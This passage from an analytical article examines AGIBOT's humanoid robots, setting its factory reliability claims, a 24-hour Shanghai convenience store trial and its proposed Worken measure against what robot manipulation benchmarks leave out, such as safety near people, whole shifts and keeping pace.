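The work began long before GO-3 Preview. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026), which calls the factory's operator Hprose, dates the G2's arrival in Nanchang to December 2025, four months before GO-2 and ten months before the GO-3 announcement. Neither 董 nor 齐 names the model that ran on the line, and AGIBOT may have changed it during the work.

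In the month when 董 reported 99.99%, AGIBOT's GO-1 ranked 21st on RoboDojo with a success rate of 0.5%. Even if the factory used a different model, the gap shows how different the two kinds of test are. On the production line, the same tablet arrives in the same place thousands of times, and engineers can adjust the station until the robot stops failing. RoboDojo moves the objects and changes the task. 董 also cautions that the factory figures reflect stability in a standardised process, not general ability in open surroundings.

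A factory also needs a level of reliability that the leaderboards can hardly measure. A robot that takes 22.5 seconds per piece handles 160 pieces an hour.

| Success rate | Failures per robot |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80 an hour |
| 98.3% | Nearly 3 an hour |
| 99.99% | One every 62 hours |

齐 reports that AGIBOT now has one technician for every ten robots and wants to reach one for every thirty. At a 98.3% success rate, ten robots running the fleet-trained policy that packed phone boxes would still need attention about every two minutes. Even if a model reached 99.9% on RoboDojo, the benchmark's 2,100 episodes would be too few to distinguish that from 99.99% with any confidence.

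AGIBOT supplied most of these figures itself. Abdullahi points this out about the company's endurance and deployment claims in *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off*, and expects wider adoption to depend on whether customers can repeat the results. A factory's records of rejected parts and stopped lines would be better evidence than a live stream.

### Twenty-four hours in a shop

Working in a shop is closer to the varied work that robot foundation models are supposed to do. On 2 and 3 November, days after the GO-3 announcement, six G2 robots worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store that stayed open to customers. They took orders, made coffee, fetched goods, served hot food, restocked and cleaned. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) describes the store as the first test of AGIBOT's full-stack technology, so the outcome depended on speech, navigation and coordination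 as well as on the model that moved the arms. It is unclear whether that model was GO-3 Preview.

AGIBOT counted 1,730 completed tasks.

| Kind of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 |
| Fetching or delivering orders | 369 |
| Patrolling and restocking | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Clearing tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Greeting and serving customers makes up 39% of the total, and much of that may have involved talking without handling objects. Still, 147 cups of coffee and 369 orders in a working shop are more than a staged demonstration.

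The counts leave out failed attempts, so they don't give a success rate. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, asks how much of the work the robots did independently. Ren Guanghui, a vice president of AGIBOT's research centre, told Gasgoo that the company tracked first-attempt success and how often people took over. Those two figures would be far better evidence of independence than the number of tasks.

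AGIBOT judged that four robots had passed and two had failed. One that passed sometimes dropped corn cobs, a mistake that a manipulation test could reveal. The two that failed had a different kind of problem. The restocking robot seldom started work on its own and couldn't keep up with the shop, and the cleaning robot drifted off its route and went out of the door.

AGIBOT has proposed its own measure for work of this sort, the Worken. According to 齐, the company calculates it as

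Worken = *N* × *T* × *E*,

where *N* is the number of active robots, *T* the hours each works without remote control, and *E* its output of acceptable work compared with a standard worker's. A robot that works alone for 20 hours at half a worker's pace earns 10. A robot with an operator hidden behind the scenes earns nothing for those hours. This is closer to what a customer pays for than a success rate, and independent auditors could make it a useful one. For now, AGIBOT both defines the measure and keeps the count.

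Most humanoid robots don't yet do jobs that such a measure would reward. Manufacturers shipped roughly 22,000 of them worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures cited by Gasgoo. More than 60% went to entertainment, performances, education and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics.

### Whether general-purpose models can do the work

The pace at Longcheer supports Yao Maoqing's argument that general-purpose models are too slow for factories. GPT-6 Astra needed roughly two minutes per decision in RoboColiseum's trial, and in that time a robot on the tablet line finishes five pieces. Yao also considers these models too costly, but he gave no figures for comparison.

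The opposing view is that a general-purpose model can plan and leave the movements to something faster. At a forum that AGIBOT co-hosted in July, Ma Yecheng, chief scientist of the robot company Dyna Robotics, said that long, complicated tasks need a slow reasoning model and a fast control model working together. Zhang Zhengyou, Tencent's chief scientist, doubted that a single small model could solve every problem and argued for separate layers for thinking, for perception and action, and for bodily reactions, as 董 reports.

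Yao largely accepts this division, since he also expects general-purpose models to take over long-range planning. He disagrees about how much that will leave for a model like GO-3 Preview to do. If planning moves to a general-purpose model, GO-3 Preview's understanding of instructions and its predictions of distant steps become less valuable, and how well it grips the cup matters more.

AMP1, a system built around a language model, has a large lead on RoboLab, which suggests that the specialists' share could shrink further. RoboLab tests manipulation, so AMP1's advantage isn't confined to planning. Its gripper also has the highest average speed of any entry, at 8.08 centimetres per second, though that figure may leave out the model's processing time between movements.

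A language model's slowness also matters less if it has to write a program only once. A model that spends half an hour writing a program for a tablet line is not needed again if the program then runs by itself. This would suit a line where little changes much better than a shop, where a customer can move the milk while the robot is reaching for it and a two-minute wait for a new plan would be unacceptable.

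Speed is therefore a good reason to use specialist policies today, but it may not remain one for long. Developers have strong reasons to make general-purpose models faster and cheaper, and GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's success rate on XDOF's physical robots within two months.

Peng Zhihui, AGIBOT's co-founder, described two possible futures at the October event. In one, general-purpose models become strong and widely available, and companies compete on connecting them to robots cheaply and reliably. In the other, models continue to depend on data from particular robots and workplaces, and the company with the most robots at work has the best data. He expects robot makers to win either way, 齐 reports. That may be right for AGIBOT as a business, but in the first future it could sell plenty of robots that run someone else's model instead of GO-3 Preview.

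### Work that the three tests leave out

Several requirements of a real job are missing from the tests, or appear only at their edges.

| Requirement | Closest thing in the three tests |
|---|---|
| Walking or driving to the work | RoboTwin and RoboDojo keep the robot at a table. RoboColiseum's organisers had Astra drive simulated robots, apparently outside the ranking. |
| Working a whole shift | RoboDojo's Long-Horizon tasks have many steps, but each episode ends at a time limit and the next begins with a fresh scene. |
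| Safety near people | No listed task has a person within the robot's reach. On RoboDojo's physical robots, staff can stop an arm that is about to hit the table, the frame or the robot itself. |
| Hands with several fingers | RoboTwin and RoboDojo use grippers. RoboColiseum's organisers tried many-fingered hands with Astra, which couldn't hold a bowl. |
| Keeping pace | RoboDojo limits simulated movement time but not the model's computing time in simulation. |

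The tests cover some tasks that shops or factories need done, such as stocking shelves and sorting packages. A model that can't do these in simulation would probably struggle with them in a real workplace.

Safety is the most serious omission for a robot that shares a room with customers. A policy could swing the robot's elbow through the space where a person would stand and still earn full marks for placing a cup. A higher score doesn't show that the robot is safer, and a model could even raise its score with faster, wider movements that would be dangerous in a narrow aisle.

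Over a long shift, gripper pads wear down, cameras get dirty, and a dropped corn cob stays on the floor until somebody picks it up. A benchmark resets the scene before each episode, so the robot never has to work around mistakes it made in earlier ones.

Ren told Gasgoo that in a shop, restocking can block the place where customers collect their orders and cleaning can block an aisle, so one delay holds up a series of deliveries. A robot has to decide when to start a job, when to wait and where not to go. The restocking and cleaning robots failed at these decisions, and scores on RoboTwin, RoboDojo or RoboColiseum would not have predicted that.
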